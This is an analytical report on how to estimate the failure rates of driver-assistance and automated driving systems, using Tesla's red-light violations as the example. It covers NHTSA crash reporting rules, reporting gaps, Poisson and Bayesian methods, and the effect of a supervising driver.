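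A company must report a crash on a public road in the United States if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash had one of these outcomes:

| Outcome | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
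| An airbag opens | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage probably exceeds $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Damage is probably $1,000 or less, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly report |

The five days start when the company learns of the crash, whether from the car's own data, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. It must report even if it hasn't verified the information.

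A "crash" requires a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company may have to report one even if its automated car hits nothing, for example when the car runs a red light and another driver swerves into a lamp post. But if the cross traffic or the car's own driver brakes in time, there is no crash to report. The order therefore doesn't cover the Model Y that set off on a red light in January 2026, or the Waymo taxis that passed school buses without touching anyone.

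Even a collision may not have to be reported. If a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) runs a red light and damages another car so badly that it needs towing, but no airbag opens and nobody goes to hospital, Tesla doesn't have to report the crash. The operator of a driverless taxi would have five days to report the same crash.

The 30-second window also includes crashes that the software probably didn't cause. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who switches the system off 25 seconds before a collision travels about 335 metres before hitting anything. The order even counts a failed attempt to switch the system on. NHTSA defends the window as an allowance for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is driving.

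A shorter window would miss some real errors. Tesla's safety statistics count a crash only if Full Self-Driving was on within five seconds of it, according to a letter to NHTSA from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, published by Markey's office (2026). If the software steered into an oncoming lane and the driver took control eight seconds before a serious crash, the crash would belong in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's statistics.

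### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The June 2025 amendment relaxed the rules. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* explains that the old rules also required makers of driver assistance to report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. Companies with automated driving systems had to report all other crashes monthly, however slight the damage. A drop in reports after June 2025 could therefore be due to the new thresholds alone.

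NHTSA left the order unchanged in 2026. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice dated 26 May, responded to 14 public comments, several of which asked for more data. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, because of the burden on companies, and also declined to add fleet mileage or details of signal timing at the scene. It called the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it wasn't currently designed for comparing technologies. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, but no proposed rule or later amendment is known.

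That is a reasonable way to decide which crashes to investigate, since NHTSA can demand more information once it suspects a defect. But the reports alone aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, because companies don't have to disclose how many cars they have or how far those cars drive.

NHTSA expects about 3,704 crash reports a year for driver assistance and 5,425 for automated driving. Yet driver assistance is installed on millions of vehicles, while Waymo's school-bus recall covered only 3,067 taxis. Stricter reporting thresholds for automated driving explain some of this difference. Companies that make driver assistance are also less likely to find out about a crash.

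### Late, missing and duplicate reports

Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and many can't send detailed crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Even then, the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. A manufacturer whose cars transmit more data can therefore report more crashes even if its system is no worse.

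Like some other manufacturers, Tesla collects crash data remotely, but many of its crash reports reached NHTSA months late. Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. NHTSA opened an audit of the delays on 19 August 2025 (AQ25002, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*). According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and told NHTSA that the fault had been fixed.

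NHTSA followed up in October with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter that lists more than 100 potentially late reports. The agency asked Tesla about outages in its databases and communication faults in its cars. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching older data that its systems had failed to flag, and whether any crashes remained unreported. As far as is known, NHTSA has not announced an outcome.

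Late reports can create a false trend. If a fifth of crashes reach NHTSA six months late, the most recent six months of data will always show 20 percent fewer crashes than occurred. An analyst might then conclude that a new software version had made the cars safer.

Some crashes may be missing altogether. In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which The Independent had covered in September 2025. According to the article's headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver rather than its software. NHTSA says on its web page that companies must report even when they disagree with the information they receive, so disputing the cause isn't a sufficient reason not to file. Tesla may have had another, valid reason, for example if the system was off.

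Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that would have reported them. The senators write that Tesla's system receives no data when this happens, and that it has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage and damaged communication equipment can affect the data it captures. Police and news reports may fill some of these gaps, since a fatal crash is hard to overlook, but police and reporters often can't establish whether the software was on.

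Duplicate reports, by contrast, inflate the count. A company files a new version of a report when it learns something new, and two companies may report the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA labels reports that belong to the same crash, but warns that the labels can be wrong or missing if a report has an incorrect vehicle number. The 2025 amendment reduced duplication by generally requiring only one company to report each crash. Companies have also sometimes reported Level 2 crashes as automated driving crashes, and vice versa, so those crashes are counted in the wrong category.

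### What the public can't see

The order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the name or version of the automation feature, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

The written account is the most important part of an incident report for understanding red-light errors. The standard fields cover things like road surface, the car's movement before the crash and what it hit. NHTSA doesn't require signal timing, but suggests that companies put additional relevant details in the written account. If a company redacts that account, an outside reader may see that a collision happened at an intersection but not who had the red light. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* raises a similar concern that redaction can hide how a crash happened.

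The senators, citing the safety researcher Philip Koopman, say that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts these details. Hiding the feature's name also means readers can't tell whether a car was using Full Self-Driving or basic Autopilot, as in the Buena Vista stop-sign crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more fatal crashes with the same uncertainty, so these crashes can't simply be added to a count of Full Self-Driving's errors.

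NHTSA receives the full reports, so redaction doesn't prevent it from spotting a pattern. It can also reject a company's claim of confidentiality. The senators suggest it hasn't rejected Tesla's claims, while NHTSA says it must follow federal law and will keep reviewing what it can release.

NHTSA itself also removes some details. The public files give the month of each crash but not the day, and leave out the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. This protects privacy but makes it harder to match a crash with a police report or to find out whether it happened just before or after a software update.

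### Complaints from owners and witnesses

Anyone can report a safety problem with an automated vehicle to NHTSA online or by telephone. No crash is required, so complaints can include a car running a red light at an empty intersection or an error that the driver corrected in time. Complaints are therefore the most useful federal source for basic errors that do no damage. This is also why they outnumbered crash reports when NHTSA opened its investigation of Full Self-Driving.

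A complaint contains only what the person noticed and chose to write down, so errors that nobody notices don't appear. A Tesla owner, for example, may know that the car ran a red light but not whether the software misread the signal.

Many unhappy owners contact the manufacturer rather than the regulator. In a separate investigation, PE24033, Tesla (2025) counted 76 consumer complaints in March 2025 but only four complaints to NHTSA. When it repeated the search in November, it counted 61 and four, and its count of field reports fell from 36 to 10. That investigation concerns a different alleged defect and the categories may overlap, so the ratio of roughly 15 or 20 to one may not apply to red lights. Still, NHTSA seems to hear about only a small share of problems, and a company's own total seems to depend heavily on how it searches.

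Publicity can also change how many people complain. The reference numbers of the 62 complaints in NHTSA's December 2025 letter to Tesla provide some evidence of this. NHTSA had 44 complaints when it opened the investigation on 7 October. The 44 lowest numbers on the December list are spread over about 98,000 reference numbers, or one complaint per 2,200 numbers. Another 11 complaints soon after them fall within about 1,250 numbers, or one per 110. The last six are spread over about 6,000, or one per 1,000.

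If NHTSA numbers all complaints in the order they arrive, there was a burst of complaints, about 20 times denser than before, soon after the investigation became news. Publicity seems the most likely explanation, though a bad software release that Tesla quickly fixed could produce the same pattern, and NHTSA may also have searched new complaints more thoroughly than old ones. An analyst who treated complaints as a constant share of errors would conclude that the cars had suddenly become much worse and then largely recovered.

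### State reports and drivers' own logs

Some states have their own reporting requirements. California collects reports of collisions and of disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving. If a car runs a red light without a collision, a disengagement report could include the error if a human driver interrupted it. If nobody did, neither kind of report would include it.

Crowd-sourced logs, in which drivers pool records of their takeovers, can include errors that never led to a crash or a complaint. But the drivers are volunteers who decide what to record, so one may log every hesitation at a green light while another logs only dangerous errors. People who keep such logs may also supervise their cars more closely than other owners. The logs are therefore better for finding kinds of errors than for measuring how often those errors occur across a fleet.

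### What a sound estimate would need

The companies probably have the best records. The senators cite a Reuters investigation in which former Tesla workers, who labelled video from customers' cars, described cars nearly hitting children and cars passing a school bus with its stop arm out. The order would not have required a report of any of this without a crash.

NHTSA's December 2025 letter asked Tesla for much of what the public sources lack.

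| What NHTSA requested | Why an estimate needs it |
|---|---|
| Miles per month with the software engaged, not engaged, suspended or in an unknown state | Miles that the human drove don't belong in the software's exposure |
| Driving software and map versions for each incident | An update may cause or remove an error |
| Location, date and local time of each incident | Failures may cluster at one intersection or one time of day |
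| Time and speed at the first warning, and at any demand to take over immediately | A late warning may leave the driver no chance to prevent the violation |
| For crashes, what the software perceived and planned | Misreading a red light and ignoring one need different fixes |

A driver travelling at 30 miles per hour who takes one second to react and then brakes firmly needs about 43 metres to stop. At that speed, the car covers 43 metres in just over three seconds, so a warning two seconds before the stop line would probably be too late unless the driver braked harder.

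NHTSA also asked how many days and miles each car in an incident had previously driven with the software. The answers could show whether errors are concentrated among new users, who may be less ready to intervene, or spread across all owners.

Even if Tesla answered all of NHTSA's questions, the data would have gaps. NHTSA asked for miles by month but not by software version, so an analyst would have to estimate how many miles each version drove. It also didn't ask how many red lights the cars approached, which an analyst would need to estimate the probability of failure on demand. The incident list covers only events Tesla knows about, so it would omit errors that drivers corrected but didn't report, unless Tesla's monitoring detected them.

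Tesla's totals will also need careful reading, because adding them up would exaggerate the number of errors. NHTSA told Tesla to count every report separately. That helps NHTSA trace the paperwork, but one crash that produced a customer complaint, a field report and a crash report would appear three times.

Compiling the list is slow. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation. Most of the results were unrelated to violations, and in January 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. After that, it expected to prepare the detailed answers for ten incidents a week. At that rate, the 80 reports that NHTSA already had would alone take eight weeks if each described a different incident.

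NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer ten of the eleven questions, and Tesla had already warned that it would need longer for some of them. The original deadline of 19 January still applied to the first question, about the cars Tesla had built and their software.

The questions and the extension memo are public, but it is unclear how much of Tesla's reply is public. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep answers confidential, but it must then supply a redacted version. NHTSA published Tesla's complaint totals in PE24033, so at least some totals for red-light errors may become public too. The mileage matters more than these totals for estimating a failure rate.

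## How is a failure rate calculated from incident reports?

The simplest estimate of a failure rate is a count divided by an exposure. If a fleet ran *k* red lights in *m* miles, then

λ = *k*/*m*.

The incident count and the miles driven have to cover the same kind of event, the same roads and the same dates, but public data on automated cars seldom match that closely.

When NHTSA opened its investigation of Full Self-Driving on 7 October 2025, it had six reports of crashes in which a Tesla had run a red light. Using only these reports makes the count more reliable because it excludes unverified complaints, but the resulting rate covers only reported crashes, not every red light that a Tesla ran.

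Mixing different kinds of report can create a false trend. Ott wrote that NHTSA was investigating 62 complaints in December 2025, up from 58 reported incidents in October. But the 58 included crash reports and media stories. Complaints alone had risen from 44 to 62, or 41 percent. Electrek (2026) put the December total at 80 violations and described this as a 60 percent jump, although a rise from 58 to 80 is 38 percent.

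The exposure comes from Tesla's running total of the miles its customers have driven with the software. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Hits Huge Milestone With 7 Billion Miles Driven* (2025) reports that the total had passed 7 billion miles by 27 December 2025, including over 2.5 billion on city roads. This is the known city figure closest to 7 October. Six crashes in 2.5 billion miles is 2.4 per billion, or about one per 420 million miles.

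That estimate is slightly low because its mileage total includes nearly 12 weeks of driving after the crash count ended. 4brad's *Tesla Earnings Call Offers Self Driving Updates, Similar Predictions* reports that Tesla gave a total of 6 billion miles on its October earnings call. If city roads made up the same share as in December, about 36 percent, the city total was about 2.1 billion miles and the rate was 2.8 crashes per billion. Dividing the same six crashes by a mileage total from 2026 would make the software look safer only because customers had kept driving.

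Other mismatches are harder to correct. The running total probably covers every country where Tesla offers the software, but the crash reports cover only the United States. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) also finds it unclear how Tesla separates highways from other roads, and some roads it classes as highways may have traffic lights.

Tesla's figures don't seem to agree with each other either. *Article 39*, a page of evidence supporting the company's requests for exemptions from vehicle rules, gives nearly 2 billion miles for 2025. But the running total grew by about a billion miles between the October earnings call and 27 December alone. The *Article 39* figure may cover only some of the cars or countries.

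### How much six crashes can tell

The same fleet with the same software could easily have had three crashes by October, or nine. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when failures happen independently and at a constant rate. If the expected count is *μ* = λ × *m*, the probability of exactly *k* failures is

*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*μ*) × *μ*ᵏ / *k*!

A fleet expected to have six crashes would have exactly six only 16 percent of the time. It would have three or fewer 15 percent of the time, and nine or more another 15 percent.

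An analyst has to estimate the expected count, *μ*, from the observed count, *k*, which here is six crashes. The lower end of the exact 95 percent interval, 2.2, is the value of *μ* at which the chance of six or more crashes is 2.5 percent. The upper end, 13.1, is the value at which the chance of six or fewer is 2.5 percent. A spreadsheet can calculate both from the chi-squared distribution. The lower end is half the 2.5th percentile with 2*k* degrees of freedom, and the upper end is half the 97.5th percentile with 2*k* + 2.

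Dividing by 2.5 billion miles gives an interval of 0.9 to 5.2 crashes per billion miles. Using the adjusted 2.1 billion miles gives 1.0 to 6.1. This difference is small compared with the width of either interval, so the calculations below use Tesla's published figure of 2.5 billion miles.

"Exact" means only that the method uses the Poisson formula itself. The common approximation, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, gives 1.2 to 10.8 for six crashes, which is too low at both ends. The exact method still requires the failures to be independent, but several of the incidents in NHTSA's file happened at one intersection in Joppa. If the six crashes were three pairs, each with a shared cause, there would be only three independent events, and the interval for the expected number of crashes would widen to between 1.2 and 17.5.

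### The reporting fraction

Let *r* be the share of the relevant failures that end up in the count. If each failure has the same chance *r* of getting there, independently of the others, the expected count is *r* × λ × *m*, so

λ = *k* / (*r* × *m*).

For the six crashes, the estimate changes as follows.

| Reporting fraction *r* | Failures per billion city miles | 95% interval | Miles per failure |
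|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.9 to 5.2 | About 420 million |
| 0.1 | 24 | 9 to 52 | About 42 million |
| 0.01 | 240 | 88 to 520 | About 4.2 million |

The right value of *r* depends on which events the analyst wants to count. It may be close to 1 for crashes serious enough that Tesla must report them, apart from late and missing reports. If the analyst wants to count every time a Tesla ran a red light, *r* must be much lower, because most of those events presumably end without a crash.

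As an invented example, suppose that one in 20 entries on red causes a crash, half of those crashes are serious enough to report, and Tesla has reported 80 percent of them by the time of the count. Then *r* is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02, and the fleet runs a red light once in 8 million city miles. If the first two numbers could each be half or double the assumed value, *r* could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.08, a sixteenfold range, while the two ends of the Poisson interval differ by a factor of six. This calculation also leaves out the violations that drivers prevented.

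More data narrows the Poisson interval but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in *r*. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports Tesla's count of 715 major collisions of all kinds in over 3.6 billion North American miles. That is 196 per billion miles, with an interval of 182 to 211. But Koopman argues that Tesla's count misses some of the most severe crashes, and others in which no airbag or similar device went off. If Tesla missed a third of the collisions, the true rate would be 294 per billion miles, far above the interval.

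An analyst can sometimes estimate *r* by comparing police records with Tesla's reports. For example, if police records identified 20 red-light crashes with the software on, and Tesla had reported eight of them, *r* would be about 0.4. This works only if the police are no more likely to find crashes that Tesla knows about than other crashes. Severe crashes are more likely to appear in both sources, so the comparison would probably overestimate *r*.

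Counts can also contain false reports. Tesla still had 8,313 records to check in January 2026, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). If one in 100 of them described a real violation, there would be 83 more violations, and if one in ten did, there would be 831 more. NHTSA also asked Tesla to include *attempted* violations, so even in a fully checked list, someone would have to separate these from completed violations before estimating how often the cars actually broke a rule.

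Relative failure rates are easier to estimate than absolute ones. If *r* is the same before and after an update, it cancels out of the ratio, and an analyst can tell that failures halved without knowing how many there were. But *r* often changes too, as it probably did when news of the investigation prompted more complaints.

### No failures, and the 275 million miles

A fleet that has had no failures doesn't necessarily have a failure rate of zero. The Poisson probability of no failures in *m* miles is *e*^(−λ*m*). Setting this to 5 percent and solving for λ gives

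λ = −ln(0.05)/*m* = 2.996/*m*, or about 3/*m*.

If the failure rate were higher than that, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5 percent. Statisticians call this bound the *rule of three*. It is one-sided, whereas the interval for the six crashes is two-sided. For a count of zero, the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval is 3.7/*m*.

One owner's clean record is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Koopman divides Tesla's 6.4 billion miles in November 2025 by the 2.9 million American cars with the feature and gets about 2,200 miles per car. Under the rule, an owner who had driven that far without a red-light failure could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate was below one per 730 miles.

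Tesla's *Article 39* reports no safety-critical events in over 230,000 tests of scenarios on fixed routes. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 77,000 tests. But tests on the same route resemble one another, so they may amount to far fewer than 230,000 independent trials, and the bound doesn't apply to roads that Tesla didn't test.

The best-known application of the rule to cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND. They asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers do. With a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is

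3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a single death. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent either way would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock's abstract, which Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, reproduces, concludes that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

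*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reaches the same conclusion for Germany. It applies the rule to the part of the software that recognises objects in camera images, whose test images people have to label by hand. Even the most favourable case needs 1.5 trillion images, and labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. This case requires the cars to be ten times safer than human drivers, allows half of the remaining risk to come from recognition errors, and assumes that one image for every ten metres of driving is enough.

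### Do the objections hold?

Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, calls Kalra and Paddock's argument untenable in its usual form. It points out that deaths are the rarest outcome, so measuring their rate takes the most miles. Human drivers have about 56 crashes with injuries or deaths per 100 million miles, and an automated fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 5.4 million miles without such a crash. For all police-reported crashes, 1.5 million miles would be enough. The website argues that a car much better than people at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too.

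That is reasonable as early evidence, but it assumes that the crashes are no deadlier than human drivers' crashes. A car that crashed a tenth as often as human drivers would kill as many people if each crash were ten times as likely to be fatal. This possibility is worth taking seriously because software that is excellent at avoiding minor collisions could still occasionally make a basic error, such as driving into fast cross traffic.

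Miles may also be the wrong unit. Driverless Future notes that interstate highways carried about a quarter of American traffic in 2015 but had only about 12 percent of the fatal crashes, so a company could improve its record by testing there. It suggests counting intersections instead, and for basic errors I find this objection convincing. By the rule of three, 3 million approaches to red lights without a failure would show that a car runs fewer than one in a million. At the invented rate of 0.5 red lights per mile, that takes 6 million miles, or three weeks of driving for Waymo's fleet in autumn 2025. The company would have to check every approach, though, not just the ones that ended in a crash.

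Fleets are also much larger than in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock expected existing fleets to need tens or hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Tesla's total rose from 6.4 to 7 billion miles in about six weeks, and at that pace its cars cover 275 million miles in less than three weeks. Humans supervised those miles, so we can't tell from them what the software would do alone. Waymo's driverless taxis, at 2 million miles a week, would need more than two and a half years. Kalra and Paddock's main point, about proving safety *before* release, still holds because both companies gathered most of these miles by putting their cars on public roads.

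Engineers might need fewer test miles if they test a car's parts separately. If a car is allowed to miss only one pedestrian in a million and has two detectors that fail independently, each detector can miss one in 1,000. About 3,700 tests of each without a miss would then be enough, instead of 3 million tests of the pair. But when Gottschalk and colleagues trained neural networks on small image-recognition tasks, the errors of even the most different networks had a correlation of nearly 0.6. With that correlation, both detectors would miss about one pedestrian in 1,700, roughly 600 times the rate expected if they failed independently. The tasks were much simpler than driving, so the exact figure may not apply to cars, but it is a good reason to measure independence before relying on it.

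Finally, Driverless Future objects that the failure rate isn't constant, because developers can correct a fault in every car at once. That is true, but an update can also raise the failure rate, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. Accounting for updates doesn't make the method more practical either, because an analyst who restarts the count after each one will take even longer to reach 275 million miles.

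### When the software keeps changing

The easiest way to handle updates is to *pool* the versions by adding up their failures and miles. The estimate of 2.4 red-light crashes per billion miles is pooled, because Tesla's running total includes years of different software. Suppose an old version had ten failures in 10 million miles and a new one had one in the next 10 million. The pooled rate is 0.55 per million miles (interval 0.27 to 0.98), while the new version's own rate is 0.1 per million (interval 0.003 to 0.56). Pooling makes the interval narrower relative to the rate, but the pooled rate describes neither version.

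Hetzner (2025) describes a crowd-sourced figure for how often Tesla drivers took over from the software. The figure combined data from before and after a major software change, and from both city and highway driving. A shift towards highway miles could have improved the figure even if the software had not improved.

A *trend model* lets the failure rate change as the miles add up. Statisticians use such models for recurrent events, which can happen to the same machine or fleet again and again. In one common version, the power-law process, the expected number of failures after *m* miles is

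*N*(*m*) = *a* × *m*ᵇ.

The failure rate is constant if *b* is 1, falling if *b* is below 1, and rising if *b* is above 1. The current rate is *b* times the average rate so far.

Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes of all kinds in an estimated 800,000 miles between June 2025 and mid-January 2026. That is one crash per 57,000 miles, with a Poisson interval from one per 34,000 to one per 105,000. Nine of the crashes happened in the first 700,000 miles and five in the last 100,000, during December and January. Fitting the power law to these totals gives *b* = 3.3 and a current rate of one crash per 17,000 miles, which would be a sharp deterioration.

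But the figure of 100,000 miles for the last stretch is an estimate and is probably too low. The fleet took a little over five months to drive the first 700,000 miles, and at that pace it would have driven about 200,000 more by mid-January. With that larger figure, *b* falls to 1.8 and the current rate falls to one crash per 37,000 miles. Even if the crash rate had never changed, five or more of the 14 crashes would fall after the first 700,000 miles about 2 percent of the time with Fortune's mileage and 18 percent of the time with the larger figure. Bad months also attract news coverage, so chance is a more likely explanation than either percentage implies.

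Even the initial figure of 700,000 miles is doubtful. According to 4brad, Tesla reported in October that its Austin cars had driven 250,000 miles in 124 days, or about 2,000 a day. At that pace, they would have reached only about 420,000 miles by mid-January, with one crash per 30,000 miles. The choice of mileage figure therefore changes the average number of miles per crash by almost a factor of two.

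*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* argues against basing safety claims on an extrapolated trend in takeovers. The trend is fitted to data from past updates, and the next update may break something that used to work.

A company's engineers can use the faults they find in testing as well as failures on the road. Foretellix's *Estimating the residual risk of ADAS / AV*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, suggests testing until new faults become rare and then taking the ones found in the last two weeks. For each fault, the engineers estimate how often it would have caused harm if they hadn't fixed it, and how severe that harm would have been. They add up the results and multiply the total by a safety factor. The reasoning is that undiscovered faults probably resemble the last ones found. Foretellix acknowledges that the method needs human judgement,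 and the safety factor in particular has no statistical basis.

### Starting from a cautious assumption

*Bayesian* methods combine new data with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believed about the failure rate beforehand. A convenient prior for Poisson counts, the gamma distribution, works like an imaginary record of *A* failures in *B* miles. After *k* real failures in *m* real miles, the average estimate is

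(*A* + *k*) / (*B* + *m*).

A cautious analyst chooses a prior with a high failure rate, so that the estimate falls only if the record is good. For example, the prior might be one failure in 1 million miles. If the old version of the software had 20 failures in 10 million miles and the new version has had one in 5 million, the analyst can treat the old version's record as partly relevant by counting only a fraction of its failures and miles.

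| Share of the old record that counts | Calculation | Estimate for the new version, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 1) / (1 + 5) | 0.33 |
| A tenth | (1 + 2 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 5) | 0.57 |
| All | (1 + 20 + 1) / (1 + 10 + 5) | 1.4 |

All three estimates are higher than the 0.2 per million given by the new version's own data. The right share depends on how much the update changed and can't be calculated from the data, so the share used should be published with the rate.

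Specifying a whole prior distribution can introduce optimism that the analyst never intended. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* therefore uses *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the analyst commits to only a few beliefs and the method assumes the worst about everything else. For example, the analyst might be willing to say only that, with probability *θ*, the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal *ε*. After *m* miles without a failure, the lowest justified confidence that the rate is below a less demanding limit *L* is

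*θe*^(−*εm*) / [*θe*^(−*εm*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*Lm*)].

Let *L* be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let the ambitious goal, *ε*, be a tenth of it. An analyst who starts out 90 percent sure that the car meets this goal needs 76 million miles without a death to become 95 percent sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An analyst who starts out only 50 percent sure needs 300 million miles, slightly more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

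The study applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's questions and found that prior knowledge helps substantially if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing begins. This condition is hard to meet for errors such as running red lights, because engineers can't inspect a trained network and confirm that it will recognise every signal. If an analyst claims 90 percent confidence without good evidence, the calculation will call for 200 million fewer miles of testing, but that reduction won't be justified.

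### What a published rate must state

A reader can't interpret a failure rate without the following information:

- the event, for example a red-light crash, any entry on red, or an attempted entry that the driver stopped
- the number of events, and whether anyone removed duplicates and false reports
- the exposure, with its source, country and type of road, and whether it is a measurement or an estimate
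- the start and end dates of both the count and the exposure
- the software versions, and how the analyst combined them
- whether a human was supervising
- the assumed reporting fraction, with a plausible range
- the statistical interval, the method behind it and any prior

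## How does a supervising driver change the measured rate?

When a driver stops a Tesla from running a red light, the software's error usually doesn't appear in crash statistics. Crash counts from supervised cars therefore measure the software and the driver together. For example, the estimate of 2.4 red-light crashes per billion city miles describes Tesla's software with customers supervising it.

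A simple formula separates the two:

crash rate = *a* × (1 − *c*) × *k*.

Here *a* is the rate at which the software would commit violations if nobody intervened. The driver catches a share *c* of them in time. The letter *k*, which stood for a count in earlier formulas, is now the share of uncaught violations that end in a crash.

Suppose the software tries to run a red light once every 20,000 miles and the driver catches 99 percent of these attempts (*c* = 0.99). The car then runs a red light once every 2 million miles. If one in 20 of those violations causes a crash, there is one crash per 40 million miles. Without the driver, *c* is zero, so the car runs a red light every 20,000 miles and crashes every 400,000 miles. Both rates are 100 times higher with the same software.

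Calculating *a* from the crash rate requires knowing *c*. With a made-up reporting fraction of 0.02, Tesla's six red-light crashes implied about one uncaught violation per 8.3 million city miles, but software with very different values of *a* could have produced that rate, depending on *c*.

| Share of attempts that drivers catch | Attempted red-light violations |
|---|---|
| 90% | One per 830,000 miles |
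| 99% | One per 83,000 miles |
| 99.9% | One per 8,300 miles |

### Why drivers don't catch a fixed share

A driver who has watched a car stop at 5,000 red lights has little reason to expect it to run the next one. People check a machine less often when it has nearly always been right, a tendency psychologists call automation complacency. As the software improves, *c* is therefore likely to fall.

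The next table starts with the software above and then makes it ten times better.

| Attempted violations | Share caught | Violations with a driver |
|---|---|---|
| One per 20,000 miles | 99% | One per 2 million miles |
| One per 200,000 miles | 99% | One per 20 million miles |
| One per 200,000 miles | 95% | One per 4 million miles |
| One per 200,000 miles | 90% | One per 2 million miles |
| One per 200,000 miles | 80% | One per 1 million miles |

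If *c*, the share of violations the driver catches, falls from 99 to 95 percent, the software's tenfold improvement only halves the number of uncaught violations. If *c* falls to 90 percent, that number stays the same, and at 80 percent the supervised cars run twice as many red lights as before.

Even an attentive driver can't catch every error, because some leave too little time. At 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes firmly for a red light has to start about 30 metres before the stop line, but an emergency stop takes only about 13 metres. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake therefore has 17 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to notice that it hasn't and press the pedal. Drivers can give themselves more time by braking earlier, but then they will sometimes take over from a car that was about to stop anyway.

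The driver has longer to react when the car sets off from a standstill on red. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the cross traffic passes 8 metres ahead, the driver has about 2.5 seconds to start an emergency stop. A swerve into an oncoming lane can leave less time, because two cars 50 metres apart, each travelling at 30 miles per hour, meet in under two seconds. A driver who looks away for two seconds could still catch the false start, but probably not the other two errors.

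There is no known published value of *c* for red lights. NHTSA has asked Tesla for records that would help estimate one. For each crash, Tesla must provide a timeline that includes whether the car classified the driver as attentive, whether it detected hands on the wheel, and when the driver steered or braked. NHTSA also asked for any tests or studies of how drivers respond to these violations, and asked how soon the car alerts the driver after detecting a possible violation.

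A single value of *c* also hides the fact that drivers catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose the software attempts 1,000 violations, 900 that develop slowly and 100 that happen fast. Drivers catch all but one of the slow ones and half of the fast ones, so 51 get through. If engineers then fix 90 percent of the slow errors, attempts fall about fivefold, to 190, but about 50 violations still get through under supervision.

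Fixing the fast errors instead has the opposite effect. The supervised car commits one violation rather than 51, so its record looks about 50 times better. But the software still attempts 900 violations, and a car with no driver would commit all of them.

### Counting takeovers instead of crashes

Estimating *a* requires a count of attempts, including the ones that drivers stopped. California publishes the nearest thing to an official count, the disengagement reports that companies testing automated driving systems there must file every year. These reports exclude takeovers by Tesla owners because the owners are using a Level 2 system.

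Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed the 14,778 disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers initiated 86 percent of the disengagements. Many did so out of caution, because they were instructed to disengage if they had any doubt. A raw count of disengagements therefore includes many cases where the software would have done nothing wrong.

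The reports are also hard to compare because each company uses its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Apple alone filed 73 percent of the reports for 2022 and 49 percent of those for 2023. The share of disengagements on streets, rather than on freeways and other fast roads, fell from about 60 percent to 24 percent between the two years, so a change in the overall rate could just reflect a change in where the companies were testing. An earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarise counted 159,840 disengagements in 3.67 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or about four per 100 miles. But two companies supplied roughly 147,000 of the reports, so the average mostly reflects their disengagements.

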